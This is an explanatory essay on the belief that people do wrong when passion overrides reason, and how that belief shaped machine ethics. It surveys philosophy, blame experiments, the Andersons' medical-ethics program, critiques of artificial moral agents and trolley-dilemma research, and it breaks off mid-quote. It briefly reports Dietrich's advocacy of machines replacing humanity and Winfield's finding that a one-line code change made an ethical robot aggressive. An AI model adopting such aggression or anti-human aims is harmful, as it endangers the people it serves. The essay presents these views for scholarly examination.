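# Passion, reason and wrongdoing: how beliefs about human moral failure shaped AI safety

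## The belief that people do wrong when passion overrides reason

The passion-over-reason view is the belief that people do wrong mainly because emotion or appetite overrides their reason, even though they know better. For example, a father screams at his child, a married woman has an affair, or a motorist chases a driver who cut him off, and the next morning each admits that it was wrong and that they knew it at the time. Philosophers have argued over this explanation since ancient Athens. People still rely on it when they judge a "crime of passion" less harshly or tell an angry child to count to ten.

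The belief bears on AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, because many people think of a computer as something that reasons without feeling. Someone who thinks emotion makes people behave badly could easily argue that such a machine would behave well. To find out whether a particular engineer or philosopher argued this way, one has to look at what they wrote. It also helps to examine separately the several beliefs that make up this one, which people usually hold together.

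### Four separate claims

1. **Knowledge.** The wrongdoer knows, at the time, that the act is wrong.
2. **Lapse.** The act happens because passion breaks the person's self-control.
3. **Remedy.** People with less passion would do less wrong.
4. **Design.** An agent with no passion at all, such as a machine, would therefore be safer than a human being.

Any of these claims can be false while the other three are true. For example, a jealous man who hits a rival may be certain, while he is angry, that the rival deserves it. Anger has distorted his judgment, so he does not know better, and Knowledge is false. But anger still broke his self-control, a calmer man would not have hit the rival, and a machine without jealousy would not have either.

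A lapse of self-control does not explain why a bookkeeper steals from her firm for two years to live as well as a neighbour she envies. She knows it is theft, and she has excellent self-control, which she needs to keep two sets of accounts straight. Yet if she had envied her neighbour less, she would not have wanted the money, and an agent incapable of envy would not have started stealing.

Dulling people's feelings might not reduce wrongdoing, even if anger and lust cause most lapses in people who know better. People take this remedy for granted more easily than the belief's other claims, but pity and guilt are feelings too, and they restrain people. A drug that dulled every feeling equally would prevent violence done in anger, but it would also remove the pity and guilt that prevent other violence, so the total might rise. Even so, a machine without feelings could be designed to behave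 well if engineers gave it fixed limits that restrained it as pity restrains people.

The design claim could be false even if all the evidence about human tempers is sound, because it goes from less passion to none and from people to machines. When a furious woman calms down, she still has her upbringing, her friends and her sense of right and wrong. A machine that has never been furious has only the goals and knowledge that its makers managed to give it. If those are bad, it has no better judgment to fall back on.

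### From Plato to Hume

Philosophers call this lapse akrasia, which means acting against one's own judgment of what is best. The Greek word means a lack of power, in this case over oneself, and is usually translated as weakness of will. In Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, Socrates describes the common opinion that people often know what is best and fail to do it because pleasure, pain or fear overcomes them. He denies that this ever happens and attributes apparent weakness to ignorance of what is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* quotes his claim that nobody who knows or even believes that a better course is open to him will continue on his present one.

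Plato moved away from this in the *Republic*. There Socrates tells of Leontius, who passes some corpses at a place of execution, longs to look, covers his eyes, and at last runs up to the bodies, cursing his eyes for wanting the sight. Desire overcomes his judgment, but Socrates draws his lesson from Leontius' anger at himself. He concludes, in the translation in *The Complete Plato*, that in such a struggle a man's "spirit is on the side of his reason". Spirit is Plato's name for the part of the soul that feels anger and cares about honour; LibreTexts' *The Spirited Part of the Soul* explains Leontius' outburst as most likely shame. Plato's better-known image, in the *Phaedrus*, is of a charioteer driving two horses, one noble and one unruly. The noble horse helps the charioteer, which people often overlook when they cite the image as a picture of reason against passion. On Plato's account,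 a person without anger or shame would have less help in resisting appetite.

Aristotle gave akrasia its classic treatment in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. The akratic person gives way even to temptations "which most people master", in words that *Weakness of the Will* quotes. He knows better but is overcome by desire, so Aristotle accepts Knowledge and Lapse for this type of person, though not for everyone. The wicked man does wrong by choice, believes he is right to, and has no regrets. Aristotle compares the akratic man to a city that has good laws but ignores them, and the wicked man to a city that enforces bad laws. He considers the wicked man worse. He also remarks that everyone thinks worse of a man who strikes a blow calmly than of one who strikes in anger, because the calm man might do something even worse if he were roused.

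Among ancient philosophers, the Roman Stoic Seneca comes nearest to recommending an agent without passion. In *On Anger* he argued that anger is useless even in war and punishment, and that a good man will defend his father out of duty and do it better if he is calm. But Seneca thought the angry man acts on a mistaken judgment, not on a separate passion that overrides his reason. The man has agreed that someone has wronged him and that he ought to retaliate, and while he is angry he does not know that he is mistaken.

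David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Reason discovers facts and finds the means to an end, but only a passion can supply the end. Hume thought that when people say reason has mastered passion, a calm passion, such as settled kindness or concern for one's own future, has overcome a violent one. If he was right, an agent without passions would have no motive to do anything, and if someone then gave it a goal, it would work out how to achieve that goal, whatever it was. Sentimentalists since Hume have held that moral judgment or motivation depends on emotion, while moral rationalists have held that it depends chiefly on reasoning.

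None of these philosophers accepted all four claims. Together, the claims look more like a popular belief than a doctrine, and psychologists have tested parts of it on ordinary people.

### How ordinary people judge hot and cold wrongdoing

In *Asymmetry in Judgments of Moral Blame and Praise*, Pizarro, Uhlmann and Salovey (2003) asked 189 Yale undergraduates to judge people in short stories who acted either deliberately or on an overwhelming impulse. In a typical pair of stories from their experiments, Jack smashes the window of a car parked too close to his, calmly in one version and in uncontrollable anger in the other. In another, he gives a homeless man his only jacket in freezing weather, either deliberately or out of uncontrollable sympathy. The students blamed impulsive wrongdoers less than deliberate ones, but praised impulsive and deliberate helpers about equally.

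If people cared only about control, they would discount both blame and praise for impulsive acts. Pizarro and his co-authors proposed that people look instead at what a person wants to want. A drug addict may crave the drug and wish he did not, and observers judge him partly by that wish. In a second experiment, with 47 students, praise for an impulsive helper dropped when the description added that he would rather not have had his generous impulse. In a third, 37 students rated how far the person wanted to have the impulse, on a nine-point scale with 5 as neutral. Helpers scored 6.8 and impulsive wrongdoers 4.8. Once the researchers controlled for these ratings, the difference between blame and praise was no longer significant. Still, 4.8 is very close to neutral, so the students were much less sure that wrongdoers disowned their impulses than that helpers welcomed theirs.

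Related research concerns the "true self", the person someone really is deep down. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people are more likely to see the true self in behaviour they consider good than in behaviour they consider bad. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the studies with 803 Americans and found the same pattern. Participants read about people who had changed, for instance from a bad parent into a good one or the reverse, and rated how true each person was now being to the deepest part of themselves. Changes for the better averaged 6.8 on a nine-point scale and changes for the worse 5.2. Asked directly, participants rated the average person's true self 72 out of 100 for moral goodness and 27 for badness. De Freitas and colleagues, in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, found the same tendency among misanthropes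 and in three cultures that stress interdependence.

This resembles the Knowledge claim in placing a better self inside every wrongdoer, but people do not equate that self with reason. In one of the 2014 studies, participants read about a man whose feelings about homosexuality conflicted with his considered beliefs. In one version he felt disgust at gay people but believed on reflection that homosexuality was acceptable. In the other he desired men but believed on reflection that homosexuality was wrong. Liberals tended to see the tolerant belief as part of his true self and the intolerant belief as outside it, while conservatives tended to do the opposite. Each group tended to identify his true self with whichever side of the conflict matched its own morals, whether that was the belief or the feeling.

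*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) tested people's judgments with a story about an assassin called John. In one version, John decides that he ought to give up killing, but the money sways him and he kills again. In the other, he decides that he ought to carry on, but a feeling that killing is wrong sways him and he quits. John acts against his own judgment in both versions, which is how philosophers define akrasia. Participants rated his weakness of will at 5.7 out of 9 in the first version and 2.7 in the second. Ordinary people seem to reserve "weakness" for lapses that lead to wrongdoing. If so, they will find many examples of weak will leading to wrong and few of it leading to right, regardless of how human motivation works.

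The same researchers reran Pizarro's stories with 327 adults, who rated blame at 7.9 out of 9 for deliberate wrongs and 7.2 for impulsive ones. Praise hardly differed between deliberate and impulsive good deeds. The contrast between blame and praise was only marginally significant this time. Participants' beliefs about the person's true self accounted for it, but their beliefs about what the person wanted to want did not. The man who smashes a window in a rage still gets most of the blame he would get for doing it deliberately. Acting quickly does not in itself reduce blame, since Newman and colleagues cite other work in which people blamed someone more for deciding quickly to do harm than for hesitating first.

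People treat passion as a partial excuse, and they tend to believe in a good self beneath bad conduct. Neither result shows that they think passion causes most wrongdoing, because none of these experimenters asked how common each kind of wrong is. The blame ratings also show that people think the man who smashes the window calmly is worse than the man who does it in passion.

### The cold-agent view

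The strong form of that second belief is the cold-agent view, which holds that the worst wrongdoing comes from a lack of feelings such as compassion or guilt. This view is as familiar as its opposite. When Newman and colleagues needed a character whom readers would accept as evil to the core, they didn't describe a man with a temper, but one with no compassion for other people, no concern for their well-being and no remorse.

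The two views start from the same picture of what a machine is but make opposite predictions about machines. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) analysed 2,399 completed online surveys in which volunteers compared 13 characters two at a time. The characters included a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and Kismet, a "sociable" robot that responds to people with its gaze, facial expressions and babbling. In each survey, volunteers compared the characters on one capacity, such as the ability to feel pain, or made one personal judgment, such as which character more deserved punishment for causing a death.

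The answers about 18 mental capacities fell along two dimensions. One, which the researchers called Experience, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and rage. The other, Agency, included self-control, morality, memory, planning and thought. According to Theriault and Young's (2014) summary, people see a robot as able to form complex goals but less able to feel pain or fear. People also rated God high on Agency and low on Experience.

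The survey defined morality as telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing. Gray and colleagues report that it was closely tied to Agency (a loading of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match) and only weakly to Experience (0.35). The pattern was even stronger for self-control. Respondents thus grouped morality with planning and restraint, well apart from hunger and fear, roughly as someone would who believes that people do wrong when passion overrides reason. They also held characters with more Agency more responsible for their actions, since judgments that a character deserved punishment correlated at 0.82 with Agency and 0.22 with Experience.

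These results are limited because Kismet was the only robot in the study and people judged it from a photograph and a short description, years before chatbots could talk fluently about their feelings. Agency also accounted for just 8% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 88% for Experience. But if the results hold, a person who sees a robot as able to plan but not to feel can find it reassuring or alarming, depending on what that person thinks makes people do wrong.

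The table compares the passion-over-reason view with four rival explanations of wrongdoing. The last is the core of the cold-agent view.

| Explanation | Does the wrongdoer know better? | What brings about the act | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passion over reason | Yes | Anger or appetite breaks self-control | A driver smashes the window of a car parked too close to his |
| Calculated self-interest | Usually | The gain looks bigger than the risk | A landlord keeps a deposit because he knows the tenant cannot afford to sue |
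| Mistaken moral conviction | No | The person sincerely thinks the act is right | A father disowns his daughter for marrying outside the faith and considers it his duty |
| Obedience and excuse-making | Partly, but an excuse covers it | An order or custom, plus a story that moves the blame elsewhere | A clerk adds a hidden fee because the manager said to and "everyone does it" |
| Missing concern for others | Knows the rule, but does not care about it | Nothing holds the person back | A man borrows an elderly neighbour's savings, never means to repay them and sleeps well |

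Psychologists call the reasoning in the clerk's case moral disengagement, which people use to excuse harm they would normally condemn. Real cases can fit more than one row. The landlord may tell himself that the tenant was dirty, and the man who hit someone in a rage may decide afterwards that it was justice. Wrongdoers' own accounts do not settle which explanation fits. If observers blame a person less when he was "not himself", a calculating offender has a motive to say he lost control. Evidence on violence gives a better idea of how often each explanation applies.

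Mistaken conviction is the hardest case for the Remedy claim. Newman and colleagues also used a story, loosely based on Huckleberry Finn, about a man named Jim who lives in a racist culture and believes on reflection that he ought to advance his own race at the expense of others. He sometimes feels drawn to treat people equally and acts on that feeling, but wishes he could stop. Jim's feelings are better than his principles, so he would do more harm if he became calmer and more consistent.

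A machine without emotions would be exempt from only the first row of the table. It could still pursue a goal at other people's expense, act on a false belief about what is right, or carry out a harmful order. It would also lack concern for others from the start, unless its builders found a substitute for that concern.

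## Machine ethics and the unemotional moral reasoner

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build machines whose own conduct is ethical. Most of its literature concerns whether to give a robot rules, a calculation to perform or examples to learn from. Some machine ethicists have also argued that such a machine could behave better than people do. A few of them said this was because machines have no emotions. Others had quite different human failings in mind, though critics often take the lack of emotions to be the reason.

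### Why a machine might behave better than people

In an early paper, *Towards the Ethical Robot*, the computer scientist Gips (1991) considered utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. He wrote the calculation as a sum, Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is each person's well-being and wᵢ is the weight the agent gives that person. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, an altruist gives himself 0, and a utilitarian gives everyone the same weight. Gips thought that perhaps most people give more weight to those they know well, and he asked whether the reader would sacrifice a close relative so that two strangers in a distant country could live.

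Anyone who gave everyone's welfare equal weight could hardly go out to dinner, because the money would do more good feeding starving children. Few people live "flawlessly as moral saints", Gips wrote, but a robot could. He imagined a government or a rich philanthropist building thousands of such robots to help people, and wondered whether anyone would like the consequences. He never blamed emotion for human wrongdoing. The diner falls short of sainthood because the theory is exhausting to follow and she wants a meal out, and she may be calm when she makes that choice. When Gips asked whose reasoning an engineer might copy, his example was Mother Teresa, whom people admired for her compassion.

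Joseph Emile Nadeau based his argument in *Only Androids Can Be Ethical* (2006) on freedom. He held that an act is free only if the agent has fully thought out the reasons for it, and that only an agent that works by strict logic can do that. People do not work that way, so if ethics requires freedom, the first truly ethical agents would be androids. This is closer to the passion-over-reason view, since feelings often stop people from acting on reasons they have thought through. But haste and muddle stop them too, and Nadeau's argument works equally well whichever is the cause. The argument also does not show that a free agent would be good, since the envious bookkeeper with two sets of accounts had fully thought out her reasons.

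The philosopher Eric Dietrich wanted machines to replace people altogether. In *Homo sapiens 2.0* (2001), he traced child abuse and rape to humans' evolutionary heritage. In a passage quoted in van Wynsberghe and Robbins's *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), he wrote that people are "genetically hardwired to be immoral" and should "exit the stage" in favour of machines that would be "a vast improvement over us". In *After The Humans Are Gone*, he again recommended building intelligent machines and then bringing about human extinction. He conceded in his chapter *Homo Sapiens 2.0* (2011) that people do become more moral, but denied that they can become moral enough for all life on Earth to flourish.

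Dietrich blames human wrongdoing on evolution, which is a broader explanation than passion. Natural selection may have given people hot tempers, but it may also have given them a settled preference for their own group, and a person can act on that preference calmly and feel justified. Dietrich's conclusion resembles the Design claim that a machine would be safer than a human being, but he argues for it differently.

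In *Robot Be Good* (2010), the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson responded to people who doubt that a machine without emotions could appreciate the feelings of those it affects. They replied that human beings are "so prone to getting carried away by emotions" that they often behave unethically. They thought a properly trained machine could perceive people's emotions and allow for them in its calculations without having any of its own. Their introduction to the 2011 collection *Machine Ethics* gives a related argument from one of Susan Leigh Anderson's papers, that people act inconsistently when emotion carries them away, whereas a programmer can make a machine follow consistent principles rigorously.

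That comes close to the whole passion-over-reason view, but in the same passage the Andersons name a second failing, the tendency to favour oneself and "those near and dear". They give no evidence of how much wrongdoing either failing causes, and what they built does not depend on how much either one causes.

### How the Andersons' system works

The Andersons borrowed their moral theory from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, any of which can give way to a stronger one. *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* gives the example of a man who has promised to clear his elderly parents' gutters when a friend, to whom he owes a favour, rings to say that her car has broken down. Ross thought the man would have to decide by intuition. The Andersons looked for a rule instead, because a machine has no intuition and because they thought people who rely on theirs tend to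 pick whichever duty suits their own interests.

The Andersons chose one kind of medical dilemma, in which a doctor recommends a treatment, a competent adult patient refuses it, and the doctor can either accept the refusal or try again to persuade him. The doctor has duties to respect the patient's autonomy, prevent harm to him, and promote his welfare. The Andersons scored each option on each duty, from +2 for fulfilling it strongly to −2 for violating it strongly, with 0 if the duty was not involved.

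In one of the Andersons' cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. The antibiotic would probably prevent complications, but these would not be severe, and he understands what may happen. The table gives their scores, with the difference between the options in the last column.

| Duty | Accept the refusal | Try again | Accept minus try again |
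|---|---|---|---|
| Respect the patient's autonomy | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| Prevent harm | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Promote the patient's welfare | −1 | +1 | −2 |

Accepting scores the full +2 for autonomy because the patient is sure of what he wants. It loses a point on each of the other duties because he will suffer some avoidable harm and miss some benefit. If the doctor added up the scores, accepting would total 0 and trying again would total 1, so she would go back and argue with him. But medical ethicists say she should accept. A point on one duty is therefore not always worth a point on another, and the rule has to capture how to weigh them.

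The dilemma can take only 18 forms on this scale. The Andersons took the correct answers from a book on medical decisions by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, believing that bioethicists agree on them. They gave a learning program four of the forms with their answers, and swapped the options in each to make an example of a wrong answer. The program started with the rule that any option is better than any other. It then added minimum differences between the scores as conditions until the rule fitted the right answers and excluded the wrong ones.

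In English, the resulting rule was that a doctor should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and if accepting it would either allow any harm or lose the patient a great deal of benefit. The man with the religious objection has made a fully autonomous decision, so the doctor should accept his refusal. Suppose instead that he refuses because of an irrational fear of pills. Accepting his refusal would now score only +1 for autonomy, because the fear is partly responsible for his decision. The other five scores stay the same and some harm would still follow, so with this one-point change the doctor should try again to persuade him.

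The rule gave the answers that ethicists would give in the other 14 cases, and the Andersons believe nobody had stated it before. They used it in MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers, and later put a version into a small humanoid robot called Nao, which reminds patients to take their medicine. Anderson and Anderson explain that a physician first tells the robot when the dose is due, how much harm could come from missing it, and how long that harm would take to develop. The scores change as the hours pass, until the rule favours a reminder. If the patient keeps refusing and could come to real harm, the robot emails the physician.

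Getting all 14 right shows only that a program can reproduce expert judgment on one narrow question. The dilemma has just three duties and two options, and the Andersons chose it partly because experts agree about it. They report no comparison with practising doctors, whether angry or calm, so the result does not show that a machine would behave better than a doctor.

### What the method removes and what it copies

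A doctor near the end of a long shift may snap at a patient who refuses treatment, or give in because she wants to go home. She may also try harder with a patient she likes. The Andersons' program would do none of this, because it has no score for whether the patient is rude, rich or related to the doctor, and it always gives the same answer to the same numbers. Those would be improvements, but only the snapping comes from losing her temper, while the other failures come from tiredness, self-interest and favouritism.

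MedEthEx still depends on a person, because it computes its scores from the user's answers to questions about the case. A doctor irritated by a patient could describe his refusal as irrational when it is only inconvenient, and the program would then advise her to press him to reconsider. Her bad temper would still affect the decision indirectly, through her description of the case.

The rule also contains any mistakes the experts share. The Andersons defend their reliance on consensus by pointing out that people now generally accept that slavery is wrong, though they once did not. A program that learned from the respected moralists of a slave-owning society would have learned a rule that permitted slavery and applied it consistently.

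Under this method, if ethicists judge two cases with identical scores differently, the designers know they have missed something and must add a duty or a finer scale. The Andersons would also keep machines out of any activity where ethicists disagree about the right thing to do. Both precautions depend on disagreement, so neither helps when all the experts make the same mistake.

The program does not show that moral judgment is possible without emotion. The Andersons built its rule from cases about which ethicists have clear intuitions, and ethicists have feelings. If respect or pity helped them see that the doctor should leave the religious man alone, then the rule depends partly on those feelings, even though the program has none.

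### The dispassionate observer

Philosophers had imagined a judge without human failings long before anyone tried to program one. They call this figure the ideal observer, and its best-known modern account is Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). On Firth's account, to say that an act is right is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer knows all the non-ethical facts and can picture them as vividly as if they were in front of him. He is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal person.

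Firth used "dispassionate" to mean only that the observer cannot have emotions aimed at particular individuals as such. His examples were jealousy, self-love and personal hatred. A judge who loathes the defendant is not dispassionate, but one who is distressed by anyone's suffering could be. Since Firth's observer must vividly picture every victim's pain while otherwise remaining a normal person, it is hard to see how he could feel nothing.

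Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu revived Firth's ideal observer in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), where they proposed software that would help people make moral decisions. Like the observer, the advisor would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but it would start from the user's own moral principles. A shopper who cares about animal suffering but knows little about farming might ask it which eggs to buy. Giubilini and Savulescu think that intuitions and emotions play a useful role in human morality, and they want the advisor to fill that role without the prejudices that come with them.

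A program easily meets Firth's narrow standard, because it has no rivals to envy. His demand for vivid imagination is much harder to meet, since a program would have only information about pain. Starting from the user's principles creates another difficulty. In the story by Newman and colleagues, Jim's feelings are better than his racist principles. The advisor would treat those feelings as an inconsistency and give him clear, consistent advice on how to advance his own race, unless its designers had ruled out such principles.

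### Objections from within the field

Some machine ethicists doubted from the start that reasoning could be neatly separated from feeling. In a talk, Wendell Wallach, who wrote *Moral Machines* with the philosopher Colin Allen, asked whether the human emotional system is "the lattice upon which our capacity to reason has been built" (Wallach, 2007). People constantly like and dislike things, he said, and these reactions determine what they think to consider when they face a hard decision. If that is right, a reasoner without emotions would be no clearer, and might not know what to consider. Some evidence from people with brain injuries suggests the same.

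Wallach thought many early systems could do without emotions, though a robot caring for old people at home would have to recognise confusion on a face. This is close to the Andersons' view of a machine that perceives feelings without having them. He and the Andersons disagree about harder cases, where nobody has listed in advance what matters.

Mark Coeckelbergh went further in *Moral Appearances* (2010), arguing that if morality depends on emotions, robots that merely follow rules would be "psychopathic" and therefore dangerous. This argument applies the cold-agent view directly to machines. But he also thought that robots might one day learn to imitate emotions convincingly, and that this might be enough for them to take part in moral life, because people also rely on how others appear and cannot see inside them.

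The most direct attack on the claim of moral superiority came from van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who examined the reasons machine ethicists had given for building artificial moral agents, robots that reason about ethics without a person's help. After quoting Gips and Dietrich, they say the assumption is that a robot would be "impartial, unemotional, consistent, and rational every time". The word "unemotional" is their own. Gips had not used it, and the sentence they quote from Dietrich is about genes. Gips and Dietrich may have been sympathetic to the argument that van Wynsberghe and Robbins reconstruct, but the quoted passages do not state it.

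Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that consistency is valuable only if one already knows the right answers, but machine ethicists want moral machines because nobody can predict the situations those machines will face. If a driverless car goes over a cliff, killing its one passenger to save five people in another car, people will disagree about whether it did right, and knowing that it would do the same again is no comfort. They add that people who hand their moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them. They called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

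They say less about emotion itself. They cite philosophers who consider moral emotions a necessary part of moral judgment, and infer that if those philosophers are right, a moral machine would need emotions, which they thought nobody was close to building. They do not argue that this view is correct. Their objection therefore shows that machine ethicists need to defend the assumption that moral judgment is possible without emotion, but leaves open whether they could.

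*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects replies from eight machine ethicists and commentators. In the part on moral superiority, none of them defends the idea that a machine would be better because it lacks emotion. The Andersons, who had once blamed people for getting carried away, now agree with Dietrich that evolution has led people to favour themselves and their own group, and that designers can leave this bias out of machines. They suggest that well-behaved robots might serve as role models.

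Alejandro Rosas came closest to the old view. Human morality is frail, he wrote, because people know the moral norms but face constant temptation to conceit, nepotism and bias towards their own group. A machine could have what Kant called a "holy will", which follows the moral law without any struggle. Rosas thus fully accepts the Knowledge claim that wrongdoers know better. But the temptations on his list need not involve any loss of control, since a manager can spend months planning to give his nephew a job.

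Other contributors to the same set of replies rejected the claim of superiority. Erica Neely expected machines to be better only in the way an ethicist is better than a layperson, through practice at keeping many considerations in mind. Alan Winfield, who had built simple ethical robots, wrote that existing ones were in no sense better moral reasoners than humans. He and a colleague had also found that changing less than one line of code could turn an ethical robot into an aggressive one, so a machine can become dangerous without becoming angry.

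In a later defence, *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan argue that emotions may be essential for good human decisions without being essential for good decisions in general. Emotions give people shortcuts and motives, and a machine might get the same benefits in another way. Guilt, for instance, may send a nurse back to check on a patient she has neglected, and a programmer could instruct a robot to go back. The analogy holds as long as the programmer has anticipated the situation. But guilt can also arise in situations nobody anticipated, and a defender of unemotional machines has to explain what would replace it there.

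### Machine ethics in 2025 and 2026

The machines whose conduct now causes most concern are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. In 2025 and 2026, developers shape their conduct mainly by training them on human writing and then on judgments of their answers, often guided by written principles. Like the Andersons, these developers rely on examples and verdicts from people. But no developer can extract from such a model a one-sentence rule that accounts for its behaviour. The Andersons considered such a rule essential. In the 2019 replies, they insisted that a machine must be able to justify its actions by citing a principle, and said they would not rely on algorithms that nobody can inspect.

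Philosophers still disagree about whether a moral agent has to feel anything. Sullins, in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, set three conditions that do not include feeling. The robot must act independently of its programmers and operators, behave in ways that people can explain only by ascribing good or harmful intentions to it, and show an understanding of responsibility. Semler, in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, now argues that an entity with no conscious experience could possess moral concepts, understand and act on moral reasons, and be responsible for what it did.

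## Experiments on quick and deliberate moral thinking

Machine ethicists disagree about whether a moral reasoner needs feelings, partly because they disagree about what feelings do in human beings. If the passion-over-reason view is right, time to think should improve people's judgments and conduct, and hurry or distraction should make both worse. Since the early 2000s, psychologists have tested versions of this prediction, using imaginary dilemmas to study judgment and games with real money to study conduct.

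### The switch and the footbridge

In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can save them by hitting a switch that turns the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one person. Most people say he should. In the footbridge dilemma, the bystander is standing on a bridge over the track beside a large stranger. He can save the five only by pushing the stranger onto the track, where the stranger's body will stop the trolley but the fall or collision will kill him. Most people say the bystander should not push him.

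Both acts kill one person to save five, and philosophers have had trouble finding a principle that separates them. One suggestion is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means, while the person on the other track is just in the way. In a variant of the switch case, though, the second track loops back to the first, so the trolley would still reach the five if nobody were on the loop to stop it. Hitting the switch then uses that person's body just as pushing the stranger does, and most people still approve.

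The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene looked for a psychological explanation instead. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001) proposed that the thought of pushing a man off a footbridge to his death sets off a strong emotional response, while the thought of hitting a switch does not. Greene developed this into a dual-process theory. According to the theory, a fast, automatic and emotional process produces most deontological judgments, which treat some acts as wrong even if they would have the best results. A slow, deliberate process that weighs costs and benefits produces most utilitarian judgments. The theory holds that the two processes conflict in the footbridge case, and that most people's judgments follow the emotional one.

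The philosopher Selim Berker (2009) points out in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* that this picture is very old, since Hume was already complaining about how often people talked of a combat between passion and reason. But Greene's version gives little support to the passion-over-reason view. In the footbridge case, emotion stops people from killing someone whom cool calculation would lead them to kill. A person who refuses to push also usually believes that pushing would be wrong, so he is acting on his judgment and not showing weakness of will. Greene was studying how people reach moral judgments, not why they sometimes act against them.

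### Brain scans and response times

The 2001 team ran two experiments with nine people in each. Participants lay in a brain scanner, read dilemmas from a set of 60 and judged whether each proposed act was "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Some dilemmas had nothing to do with morality, such as whether to travel by bus or by train. The researchers divided the moral ones into "personal" dilemmas, in which someone directly causes serious bodily harm to particular people, and "impersonal" ones. Personal dilemmas included pushing the stranger and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat, while impersonal ones included hitting the switch and keeping the money from a lost wallet.

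Personal dilemmas produced more activity in three areas that earlier researchers had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory, which holds information while a person uses it. One of the working-memory differences did not reappear in the second experiment. The scans fit the theory, but Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, note that some of the supposedly emotional areas also respond to how much detail a person is holding in mind. They add that the 2001 scans compared one set of dilemmas with another, not people who approved of an act with people who rejected it. Greene's group looked at people's answers in a larger study in 2004, and found that activity in one of the emotional areas was associated with *utilitarian* answers. Greene and his co-authors therefore gave up the simplest version of the theory, in which emotion contributes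 only to non-utilitarian answers.

Response times looked like better evidence that emotion affects the verdict. If people who approve of pushing the stranger must first overcome an emotional response, they should take longer to answer. In the second experiment, people took an average of 6.8 seconds to approve of the action in a personal dilemma and 5.0 seconds to disapprove. There was no such delay in the other dilemmas.

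Berker explains why those averages mislead. The personal dilemmas included some that nearly everyone rejects at once, such as one in which a young architect considers pushing his unpleasant boss off a building. Suppose ten people answer both this dilemma and the footbridge one. All ten reject the architect's plan in three seconds. On the footbridge dilemma, five approve and five disapprove, and everyone takes seven seconds. The five approving answers then average 7 seconds and the fifteen disapproving ones 4.3, even though approving took no longer than disapproving on the footbridge dilemma.

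McGuire and three colleagues reanalysed the original data without the dilemmas in which almost nobody approved of the proposed action, and the predicted pattern disappeared. Greene accepted in *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction* (2009) that they had overturned his interpretation of the response times, but maintained that much other research still supported the theory.

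### Distracting and hurrying people

Some of that support came from an experiment that interfered with deliberation. In *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008) gave 82 students difficult personal dilemmas, such as whether to kill a crying baby to stop enemy soldiers from finding and killing a group of townspeople. During some of the dilemmas, digits also ran across the screen, and the students had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. This kind of distraction, which psychologists call cognitive load, should hamper a deliberate process but not an automatic one.

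The distracting digits slowed down utilitarian answers but not the others, as the theory predicted. But participants gave utilitarian answers about as often with the distraction as without it. If deliberation produces these verdicts, interfering with it should have made them rarer. According to Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, the researchers thought, perhaps rightly, that participants had pushed through the distraction to reach the answer they would have given anyway.

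Other researchers have looked for the missing effect, with mixed results. Trémolière and Bonnefon had people memorise patterns of dots while considering whether to kill one person to save others. Quinlan and Cohen report that memorising a complicated pattern made people less willing to kill one to save five, but made no difference when killing one would save 500. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) reviews several other experiments in which distracted people gave fewer utilitarian answers.

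In the largest test, reported in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög and colleagues (2016) made 543 people answer dilemmas under time pressure and another 559 wait before answering. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time and the group that waited 45.3%. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction from what Greene's theory predicts. A separate experiment with 311 people found no significant effect of cognitive load either. Quinlan and Cohen also cite a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, that found no convincing evidence that slow reasoning overrides a fast deontological response.

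Bago and De Neys (2019) tested the order of events more directly by asking people to answer each dilemma with whatever came to mind, then think it over and answer again. If utilitarian answers come from correcting an emotional reaction, people should start with a deontological answer and change it to a utilitarian one. Quinlan and Cohen report that this happened in about 11% of cases, while in about 74% people gave a utilitarian answer both times. Of the final utilitarian answers, 87.5% matched the person's first answer.

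Most people who gave the utilitarian answer after deliberating had also given it at first, so deliberation seldom produced it. *Dual processes and moral conflict*, by Białek and De Neys, reports evidence that even people who give deontological answers under cognitive load sense that saving more lives matters. The utilitarian and deontological answers may both be intuitions, and deliberation may only settle which is stronger.

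### Greene's case for deliberation, and Berker's objection

Greene also thinks that his research bears on how people ought to make moral decisions. He compares the brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick and work well for ordinary portraits and landscapes. Manual mode is slower, but a photographer can use it for a scene the manufacturer never thought of. He told Harvard Magazine, in *Joshua Greene studies the scientific basis for moral decision-making*, that the trick is to know "when to point and shoot and when to use ...".

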